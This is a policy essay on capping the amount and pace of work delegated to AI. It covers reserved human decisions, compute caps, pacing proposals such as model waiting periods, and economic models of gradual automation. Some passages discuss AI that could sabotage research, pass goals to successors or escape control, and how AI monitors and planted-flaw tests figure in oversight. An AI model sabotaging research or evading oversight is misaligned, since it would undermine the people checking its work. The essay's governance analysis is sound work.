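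Under California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. This restriction covers only the decisions most likely to harm patients, so insurers can still use AI to speed up approvals.

Rules like these can result in a person merely signing off on decisions that software has in effect made. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

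The use of nuclear weapons suits this approach well because the decision is rare, easy to define and potentially catastrophic. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that a month earlier a US national security memorandum had barred the use of AI to get round launch protocols. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use these weapons. These measures do not prevent AI from producing the warning of an attack, and a president may have only minutes to respond to that warning.

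In November 2026, according to the American account, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi extended the principle to other military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

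The difference matters because, under the narrower version, AI could carry out a minor strike alone, or choose every target in a major operation once a person had launched it. "Involved" could also mean anything from giving the order to watching a screen. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A more binding rule could come from the US Congress. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep people in authority over lethal force.

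A list of reserved decisions doesn't limit the total amount of delegation, however strict its wording. AI could take over all the work surrounding a reserved decision, until the person who makes it depends on AI for the facts, the options and the staff to carry it out. Governments can also shorten the list, as Britain did.

### Minimum human shares

A human minimum requires people to do at least a set share of a given kind of work. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month and must leave 20% of them to officials. It could satisfy the rule by giving them the 2,000 easiest claims, so the rule should require random assignment. Random assignment would also let the office compare the officials' error rate fairly with the AI's. If officials made mistakes in 5% of cases and AI in 2%, the minimum would cause about 60 extra wrong decisions a month. Claimants would bear the effects of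 those mistakes so that the office kept people who could do the work.

A minimum human share does not limit the total amount of AI work. If the office grew to 100,000 claims a month, AI could decide 80,000 of them, eight times the office's original workload.

A ratio of staff to workload gives a firmer limit. California's hospitals, for example, must have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care. If a similar rule let one trained reviewer supervise at most 20 AI agents, a firm with 30 reviewers could run at most 600. This would tie the total to the firm's oversight capacity, although the regulator would have to lower the 20-agent limit as each agent did more work.

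Employers would have an incentive to keep these jobs as cheap and undemanding as possible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A subsidy would give employers less reason to evade the minimum, but they could still give people work that doesn't matter.

### Case-by-case approval

A legislature can also ban AI from sensitive functions by default and then approve particular systems. O'Keefe (2026) proposes this for the US government in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values, must obey the law and can face prosecution if they break it. A government could build AI systems that always obey, and one such system might eventually do the work of an entire department.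 The Senate must already confirm the head of that department, so O'Keefe argues that Congress should also approve the system that does the department's work.

Under the proposal, Congress would define "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. It would authorise testing and low-risk classes of system in advance, possibly including AI limited to one narrow task. For anything else, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, its permitted users and the later changes that would be allowed. Congress could amend the president's submission and would approve it through an ordinary law, with an optional expiry date. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

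O'Keefe prefers this to relying on general rules alone because Congress cannot foresee every choice that goes into an AI system but can judge a finished one. He imagines a system that combines data the government already holds lawfully, finds possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. A government could use it only against its opponents. Each prosecution might be valid, and a defendant would struggle to prove they were selected for political reasons.

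O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise, so it might block systems that the government needs. He replies that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous, and he proposes a new expert office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. This reply shows why oversight is needed, but not that Congress would do it well. A Congress loyal to the president is a greater danger than a gridlocked one because it might approve whatever the president asked for, while gridlock would at least leave the ban in place.

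The plan also has the same weakness as British Columbia's well permits. Congress could approve ten systems, each on its merits, and find that together they had replaced most federal investigators. O'Keefe's plan would let Congress expand a deployment in stages but does not require it to add up the deployments. Congress could fix this by requiring each proposal to state how much of the function people would still perform, taking into account every system already approved.

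Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for guidance in administrative law, which governs how Congress delegates power to expert agencies. Congress faces a similar problem there, because an agency knows more than the legislators who created it and may drift from its purpose. Several legal rules reduce that risk:

- Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.
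- The agency must give its real reasons for a decision, so a court can check how it decided even if the judges can't assess the technical merits.
- The agency must usually let the public comment before it makes a rule.

Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, might stay with people or with AI under close human instruction. For example, an AI company could let AI do the research for a safety threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. It could also let AI decide where to concentrate safety testing, as long as a person approves any very large shift.

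Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits AI poorly in many places. The duty to give reasons is one example, because an AI system can write a persuasive explanation that had no part in its decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually provide a better check on AI systems than courts have on human officials.

Administrative law is a discouraging model for a cap on total delegation. Courts ask whether each delegation has an intelligible principle, not how much power Congress has delegated in total. When Caputo wrote, the Supreme Court had not struck down a law for lacking such a principle since the 1930s, and the powers of federal agencies had grown greatly in that time.

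### Compute totals

Regulators can add up compute much more easily than decisions. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This cumulative count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its developer has extra duties, such as testing it for serious risks and reporting incidents.

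The Act does not add up compute across models. A developer could train 100 models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, 90 times the threshold in total, and none would trigger the presumption. For the industry as a whole, the rule therefore works as a level threshold on each model. The rule also counts only training compute, so it doesn't measure how much work a model does afterwards.

*How to not build AGI*, another chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two hard caps. At most 10²⁷ FLOP could go into any output of an AI model, including the model's training, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both caps, and would prohibit any system above either one until an international agreement lifted that cap. Aguirre's main aim is to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), not to limit everyday delegation.

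The counting method nevertheless comes close to a budget for unsupervised work. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the total for an output includes the training of any larger model that supplied training data, and any earlier AI output that contributed to it. It excludes discarded trial models. The count stops wherever a person significantly changed the input.

Read literally, this cap limits how long AI can build on its own work without a human contribution. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and running at the maximum speed, with each output feeding into the next, would reach the cap after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. A significant change by a person would restart the 58 days. The word "significant" is the weak point, because a company could have an employee rewrite a paragraph every eight weeks and call that a significant change.

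Better algorithms would also weaken the caps. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same rate applied to the most capable models, in three years 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁷ now, so the cap would have to fall to about a sixteenth of its original value. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower it.

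Neither cap limits how many systems people run. A thousand systems at the maximum speed would together perform 10²³ FLOP per second, even though each complied with the speed cap. A government could turn the speed cap into a limit on the total by setting one national allowance for agents that act without human approval and dividing it among users. This would raise the same disputes over shares as carbon allowances do. The government would still need a list of decisions reserved for humans, because an agent needs very little compute to approve an air strike or refuse an asylum claim.

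## Capping the pace of delegation to AI

A company under a cap on total delegation could use up its whole allowance in a month, before its staff have learned to check the extra work. A limit on the rate of delegation would spread the same transfer over a longer period. The regulator would not need to know how much delegation is too much, but would have to choose a maximum rate and a unit to measure it in.

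### A worked limit on AI-led research

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, an average rise of just over 4 percentage points a month if the share started at 1%.

Suppose a regulator had capped the rise at 2 percentage points a month from February. The share could have reached 13% by August, half the real figure, and would have taken 12.5 months to reach 26%. Suppose instead the cap had been 20% of the share's current value each month, allowing it to rise from 1% to 1.2%, then to 1.44%. The share would have been only 3% in August and would have taken about 18 months to reach 26%.

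The second limit is stricter than the first only while the AI-led share is below 10%. Above that, growth of 20% a month is more than 2 points. A third option is to limit how fast the human-led share of research may shrink, for example by at most 5% of its current value a month. The table compares the three limits, starting from an AI-led share of 1%.

| Limit | Months to 26% | Months to 90% | Months to 99% |
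|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led share rises by at most 2 points a month | 12.5 | 44.5 | 49 |
| AI-led share grows by at most 20% a month | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| People-led share shrinks by at most 5% a month | 6 | 45 | 90 |

The last stretch before full automation matters most because, by the formula given earlier, research runs ten times as fast at 99% as at 90%. The 20% limit would allow the rise from 90% to 99% in about two weeks and the 2-point limit in four and a half months, while the limit on the people-led share would spread it over almost four years. However, the limit on the people-led share would not have slowed the rise Anthropic reported between February and August. A regulator who fears a sudden acceleration near full automation should choose the limit on the people-led share, and one who thinks companies are already moving too fast should choose the 2-point limit.

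The baseline also affects the two limits on the AI-led share differently. If Claude led 0.5% of the research in February, the 20% limit would delay every later date by almost four months, but the 2-point limit by only about a week. The definition of "AI-led" matters more than the baseline's effect on either limit. On the broader measure that put AI's share above 90% in August, a 2-point limit would allow the remaining work to be delegated to AI within five months.

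### What the pacing proposals would limit

The main proposals aim at pacing, which means deliberately delaying the development of AI systems of a given capability. Pacing slows delegation indirectly, since companies cannot hand work to models that do not exist yet. But the proposals do not limit the share of work that AI does, so a company could comply with most of them while delegating all of its research to an older model.

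In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to use it yet or propose a specific pace.

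Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and published definitions do differ. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines it as intervening to delay the arrival of AI at a given capability level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as making sure that companies take enough time to align their models (make them pursue the goals their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this. A company whose safety work kept up with its research could satisfy Amodei's definition without delaying anything.

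Leicht responds to the confusion by separating three kinds of pacing: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. He argues for settling the details soon because, if rapid progress alarms politicians before anyone has prepared a workable design, they may simply shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

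Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law requiring a company to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

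The waiting period needs a precisely defined start, because a company can save a working version of a model at many points during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would start the wait when the company files a short digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor. Until the wait ends, staff could only test that version for safety or continue training it. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90, since some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named version, for example to counter another model that was already doing damage.

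**A minimum age for research models.** The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a much longer lag. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

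The age rule is one of four options that they would introduce roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause on making models more capable. Another sets minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. The last is a ceiling on risk that independent assessors would enforce. They recommend choosing the age rule or the compute minimums, but not both.

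Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on this work and 19% on serving customers. Under a 15% cap, it would move most of that 64% to serving customers and to safety work. Any job that makes models more capable would count towards the cap, even if it also made them safer. The proposal depends on regular disclosures of compute use that auditors can check.

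### How much delay the models predict

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence (ASI). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated their effect on two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean estimated how far a compute cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The table shows their results.

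| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
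| 15% cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

A waiting period achieves so little because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the last. Under a 60-day wait, researchers use the previous model for 60 of every 90 days. Over the full 90 days, they do as much as they would have done in 80 days with the newest model, so they lose 11% of their pace. A 14-day wait would slow them by less than 3%. Under the nine-month rule, they would always be three models behind and would lose 42%.

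A fixed wait does become stricter as progress speeds up. If new models came every 20 days and each still brought a 20% gain, a 60-day wait would keep researchers three models behind, the same lag as under the nine-month rule when models come every 90 days. The wait therefore restrains runaway acceleration more than it does ordinary progress.

A compute cap, by contrast, has its largest effect at the start. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the compute it receives. Halving research's share of compute would then cut the pace to 71% of its previous value, and reducing the share from 64% to 15% would cut it to 48%. But the cap limits only the share, and in Gan's scenario the company's total compute doubles every six months. After about a year, 15% of the total would be as much compute as 64% was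 at the start.

A regulator who wants a lasting slowdown might therefore limit the growth of research compute as well. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans). This result rests on the assumption that software progress depends on compute for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

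In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean consider compute caps about as good as minimum ages for models used in research, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a minimum age restrains it later.

The choice between a waiting period and a compute cap depends partly on why research is speeding up. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the figure below 50%, because a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers become more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a compute cap would directly address much of the cause that a waiting period would leave untouched.

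All the estimates in the table are uncertain, and not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI takeoff, so their results only weakly confirm Lifland's. Lifland reports medians from wide distributions and generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A company that could exempt small improvements might make many of them and lose less time.

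The underlying forecast is also sensitive to assumptions about what AI will learn to do well. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model that separates the skill of getting a small experiment to work at full scale from the skill of judging whether its result will matter in practice. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts by June 2027. If AI improves more slowly at judging practical importance, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is larger than any delay in the table.

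### Whether the delays are too short

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, six waits would delay this by 84 days in total. That estimate is generous because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors follow.

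Amodei replied, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor. Lifland agrees that a 14-day wait has a "non-negligible" effect and sees value in practising the technique. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement.

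Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By that standard, the proposed waits are too short. Between Gould and Bostock's two results, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a company would need to wait about six months to gain one year. This rough estimate suggests that the law would have to start at two or three times the proposed period, or that the agency would have to lengthen it quickly.

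A short delay can still be useful if people use the time well. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland's model suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly low. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. The length of the delay does not show whether this work made the next model safer.

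### Progress that builds up behind a limit

If companies keep improving their methods while a limit stops them from using the results, they could release the accumulated progress in a burst when the limit ends. Suppose better methods triple what a company can get from the same compute each year. If the company trains a new model every three months, each model brings a gain of about 1.3 times. If it trains nothing for a year, the next model brings the whole threefold gain at once. Average progress is the same in both cases, but the pause leads to a much larger single step, which a speed limit should prevent.

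The objection is strongest against limits on training. Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. More capable models tend to have lower perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two concerns Anthropic has about limiting pretraining in this way. Companies could use the time to find better training methods, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results and has its own alignment problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, so a limit on pretraining would have missed most of that gain.

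AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for a burst of progress to follow a limit on training compute. The limit must end suddenly or someone must evade it, and progress must be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit. The designer of such a limit can make both conditions less likely.

A cap can rise gradually, so that there is no single date on which everything becomes legal. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes with a variable rate, instead of a pause. Nobody knows exactly when extra time will be most valuable, so a pause could easily come too early, and lifting it before that point might even leave less time later. A rising cap can still allow a burst of progress if companies save up unused room under it, so the rule should also limit how far one model may exceed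 the last.

To limit catching up, the cap can cover experiments as well as training. If new methods must be tested in large experiments, a company allowed to use 15% of its compute for research will find fewer of them and have less to release later. But if AI can find better methods with little compute, a cap will not stop them from accumulating. The two sides disagree about whether large experiments are needed. Tadepalli's estimate and the models above support the view that they are, but don't settle the question.

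A waiting period carries less of this risk because training continues and each new model comes into use after a fixed time. This is one reason annawang would restrict the use of a model rather than the training of the next one. Even so, researchers could queue up experiments during the wait and start them all the day it ends.

### Speed triggers in company safety policies

Some AI companies already have thresholds based on speed, but these trigger precautions and do not directly cap the pace. One is Anthropic's threshold, described earlier, of two years' progress in one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a higher threshold as part of its definition of "critical" self-improvement. It is met if AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

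These thresholds permit rapid progress. A company could stay at four times the 2024 pace without ever meeting OpenAI's speed test, and it would make four years of progress every year. The test also requires the faster pace to last for several months, so a company would meet it late. At five times the 2024 pace, a company would make 15 months of progress in the three months it might take to confirm the trend. OpenAI's definition partly addresses this delay by including an early sign, an AI agent that can outperform human research scientists.

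The measurements can also be disputed. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is close to Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one, though the two figures may not use the same baseline. If a threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, whether a company has crossed it could depend on whether METR's or Tadepalli's view of AI's contribution is used. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could attribute more of its progress to extra compute.

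### Risk adds up at a permitted speed

Limiting the pace of delegation to AI or the risk taken each month does not cap the total. Lifland and colleagues give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of their ceiling on risk, where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

If the risk is 1% in each month, the chance of catastrophe within n months is

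1 − 0.99ⁿ.

At the example's ceiling of 1% a month, the cumulative risk is 11% after one year, 45% after five and 70% after ten. The ceiling also applies to each company separately, so if five companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the total would reach 45% in a single year. To keep the total below 5% over five years, a regulator would have to limit the combined risk to about 0.085% a month, less than a tenth of that ceiling.

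Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% as an illustration, and a real company might stay far below it most of the time. But a regulator that chooses a monthly figure also implicitly chooses a total. It should therefore set a cumulative risk budget first and divide it by the number of months the danger is likely to last. The budget would have to cover all companies together, and it would not restart each year, because risk already taken does not diminish with time.

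Slowing down can increase the total risk. Gan distinguishes the risk of each month spent with a model of a given capability from the risk of each step up in capability. A slower pace spreads the same steps over more months, so the monthly risk accumulates for longer while the risk from the steps stays the same. If a model in use carries a risk of 0.5% a month, for example, the total is 8.6% over 18 months and 16.5% over 36 months. Doubling the time helps only if people use it to make the models safer, either by roughly halving the monthly risk or by reducing the risk of each step.

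### Tying the pace to oversight capacity

A limit tied to oversight capacity would be based on a measurement of how fast people can learn to check AI's work, unlike any of the figures proposed so far (14 days, nine months and 15% of compute). If each AI task needs h hours of human checking and staff have C hours a month for it, AI may do at most C/h tasks a month. Delegation may then grow only as fast as C/h does.

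Suppose staff can do 600 hours of checking a month and each task takes half an hour to check, so AI may do 1,200 tasks a month. The company then adds 3% to its checking hours each month through hiring, while better tools cut the checking time per task by 5% a month. AI's work may grow by about 8% a month and double in under nine months. But if new models produce work that is harder to follow, and the checking time per task rises 5% a month, the company has to reduce AI's work by about 2% a month despite the hiring. A waiting period or a fixed number of points a month would still let AI's work grow.

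This kind of limit gives a company a reason to invest in oversight, since better checking is the only legal way to delegate faster. It also allows for different rates of learning. Gan cites work by Koh and Sanguanmoo that derives an adaptive speed limit for a firm that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. People understand AI agents better after working with them, so the safe pace may rise with experience, and a fixed limit would waste some of that learning.

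ronbodkin takes a similar approach in a model of AI research. Researchers divide their time between carrying out experiments, judging the results and overseeing agents. Pacing appears as extra work for them, because they have to understand what the agents did and take responsibility for it. Every hour of that work is an hour that does not go into faster research, so the requirement slows progress without any cap on compute.

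The main difficulty is that h and C are easy to manipulate. A company can report that a task needs ten minutes of checking when it needs an hour, or count a hurried approval as a full review. If AI monitors count towards C, a company can expand its capacity by running more of them, and the limit no longer depends on people. A regulator could instead measure how many planted flaws the whole system misses, as discussed earlier, and count AI monitors only to the extent that they reduce that number.

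Pachocki proposes a simpler way to tie a limit to oversight, in which developers would agree not to cross a given perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The limit is a level threshold that rises in steps. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of it good but inferior to other kinds of pacing, partly because companies could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was. Pachocki lists further problems, including progress that happens outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing perplexity between companies.

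Someone also has to decide whether a company has met any condition of this kind. The AI Futures Project regards a risk ceiling as the best system in principle, but Lifland and colleagues warn that it depends on subjective assessments and so works badly under a malicious or incompetent government. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of the science. That is an argument for measures such as compute caps, which are cruder but depend less on judgement.

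A regulator could combine the two by using the oversight test only to slow a company down. For example, the AI-led share of research might rise by at most 2 points a month, and not at all after a month in which reviewers missed more than 5% of planted flaws or their backlog of unchecked work grew. A company that cheated on the test could gain no more than 2 points a month. If its oversight stopped improving, its share would stop rising, which a fixed cap on the rate would not ensure. The rule would still need a way to reverse delegation if the miss rate stayed high, because holding the share constant would let work continue without proper checks.

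## What a slower pace costs and what it buys

The designer of a limit of 2 points a month has to justify that number. Slowing a technology postpones its benefits, so the designer has to know what the extra time is for. Economists have modelled three uses for it: learning whether the technology does lasting harm, letting workers leave the jobs it takes over, and cushioning workers who cannot borrow while they retrain.

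### Learning before the damage is permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, which arrives at random at a rate of λ a year. Every sector then using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and a fraction η of those sectors cannot switch back.

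People in this model learn only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If μ starts at 20% and a disaster would take an average of 20 years to arrive, μ falls to 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the yearly gain outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first.

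In the main example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology:

| Growth of new technology | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 0% | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
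| 3.8% a year | Under 1% | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% | 100% |

The more powerful technology should take longer to spread, because the damage grows with its power. Its benefits also lie mostly in the distant future, so a delay now loses relatively little. This second reason depends on the growth rate being just below the model's 4% discount rate.

A cap that rose by the same number of points each year would fit these paths badly. It would allow too much at the start and too little later. An economy-wide cap would also leave open which sectors switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could produce the right path. The yearly tax equals

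μ·λ·η × (yearly harm to others) / (ρ − g),

where ρ is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the new technology. If a disaster would cost outsiders as much each year as the sector produces, and g is 2.6%, the tax starts at 36% of output and falls to 6% by year 40.

A single tax rate for all sectors may fail because the first firms to switch to the technology are those that would suffer least from it themselves, even if they would do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from disinformation. If regulators can't tax each sector separately, they could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

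The result depends on damage that people cannot undo. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that early trials in a few sectors may be worthwhile if people learn about the dangers by using the technology, and that faster adoption can be best if other rules prevent misuse. The result also depends on the assumed timescale. If a disaster would take five years to arrive on average instead of twenty, 71% of sectors should have switched by year 20 in the slower-growing case, compared with 3% in the table.

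### Workers who need time to change jobs

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2023) studies a technology that makes everyone better off in the long run but hurts some workers during the transition. A machine becomes able to do certain jobs and gets cheaper every year. Wages in those jobs fall to the cost of the machine, including any tax on it, and workers leave for other jobs at a limited rate.

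Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of routine work in the United States. People in routine jobs in 1985 had 16% less wage growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model explains this if only 2.7% of the affected workers change jobs each year, so about three-quarters would still be in the same kind of job after a decade. The best policy in the model is a tax on automation of 10% to 12.5% for the first ten years, which then falls towards zero. The tax cuts the displaced workers' welfare loss from 6–8% to under 2%, and reduces other workers' gain of 7.5% by one or two percentage points.

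A tax does less damage than slower technical progress. Suppose firms could automate 100 tasks, with savings spread evenly between $0 and $100 a task. A tax of $10 a task would stop firms from automating the ten tasks that save the least, which loses about $50 in savings, and would raise $900 from the other 90. If the machines instead saved $10 less per task, society would lose the same $50 and also the $900. Both would protect wages equally. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, progress at half the speed would have lowered overall welfare by 0.2%, even with no tax in place.

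Advance notice also helps. When workers in the model can save, the best tax prevents automation for the first six years so that they can build up savings. This is equivalent to announcing a technology six years before starting to deploy it.

There is no case for a tax if the government can identify the displaced workers and pay them directly, and the case is weaker if workers move quickly to new jobs. Colombia cut its import tariffs sharply over two years, starting in 1990. Under the model, cuts that fast would be justified only if about 20% of affected workers changed jobs each year, but Lehr and Restrepo estimate 3%. A tax can discourage people from leaving a declining job, which is a reason to phase it out sooner.

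### Workers who cannot borrow

A clerk whose pay drops for five years and then recovers would like to borrow against the later income, but few banks would lend to someone who has just lost a job. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that when displaced workers cannot borrow, firms automate faster than is efficient. A firm weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate and ignores its displaced workers' much greater need for money now than later. Slower automation keeps their wages up in the years when they need the income most, so a government might choose it even if it did not care about inequality.

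Under Beraja and Zorzi's best policy, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. If automation closes the same share of the remaining gap each year, it gets 27% of the way in the first decade instead of 35%. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over ten years and reaches zero around year 25. Displaced workers gain 0.80% in welfare, other workers lose 0.19%, and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

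Achieving the same benefit by paying displaced workers would cost about $19,000 per worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. On the same basis, the US programme that helps workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade has a budget worth $27.6 billion. Many governments subsidise investment and could start by suspending those subsidies, so Beraja and Zorzi don't conclude that a net tax on automation is necessary.

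This argument may apply less to AI than to robots. Beraja and Zorzi point out that AI for language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. But they also find larger gains from a slowdown when wages diverge faster than they did after 1980, and AI could cause this.

### Choosing between a cap and a tax

Both labour models support a temporary tax on use. A cap on use could have much the same effect if the government auctioned permits, because the least valuable uses would drop out and the public would collect the revenue. A limit on developing new models, such as a waiting period, is closer to the slower progress that Lehr and Restrepo consider. It delays the most valuable uses along with the least valuable and raises no money, so protecting jobs is a poor reason to impose it.

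These tax rates do not carry over to AI, however. Lehr and Restrepo assume machines that eventually cut costs by about 30%, but suppose AI does $100 worth of a person's work for $10. A 10% tax would raise the price to $11 and deter almost nobody, and only a 900% tax would make the person competitive again. When AI is this cheap, a regulator who wants a particular pace needs a cap, because small errors in estimating AI's cost could make a tax either useless or prohibitive.

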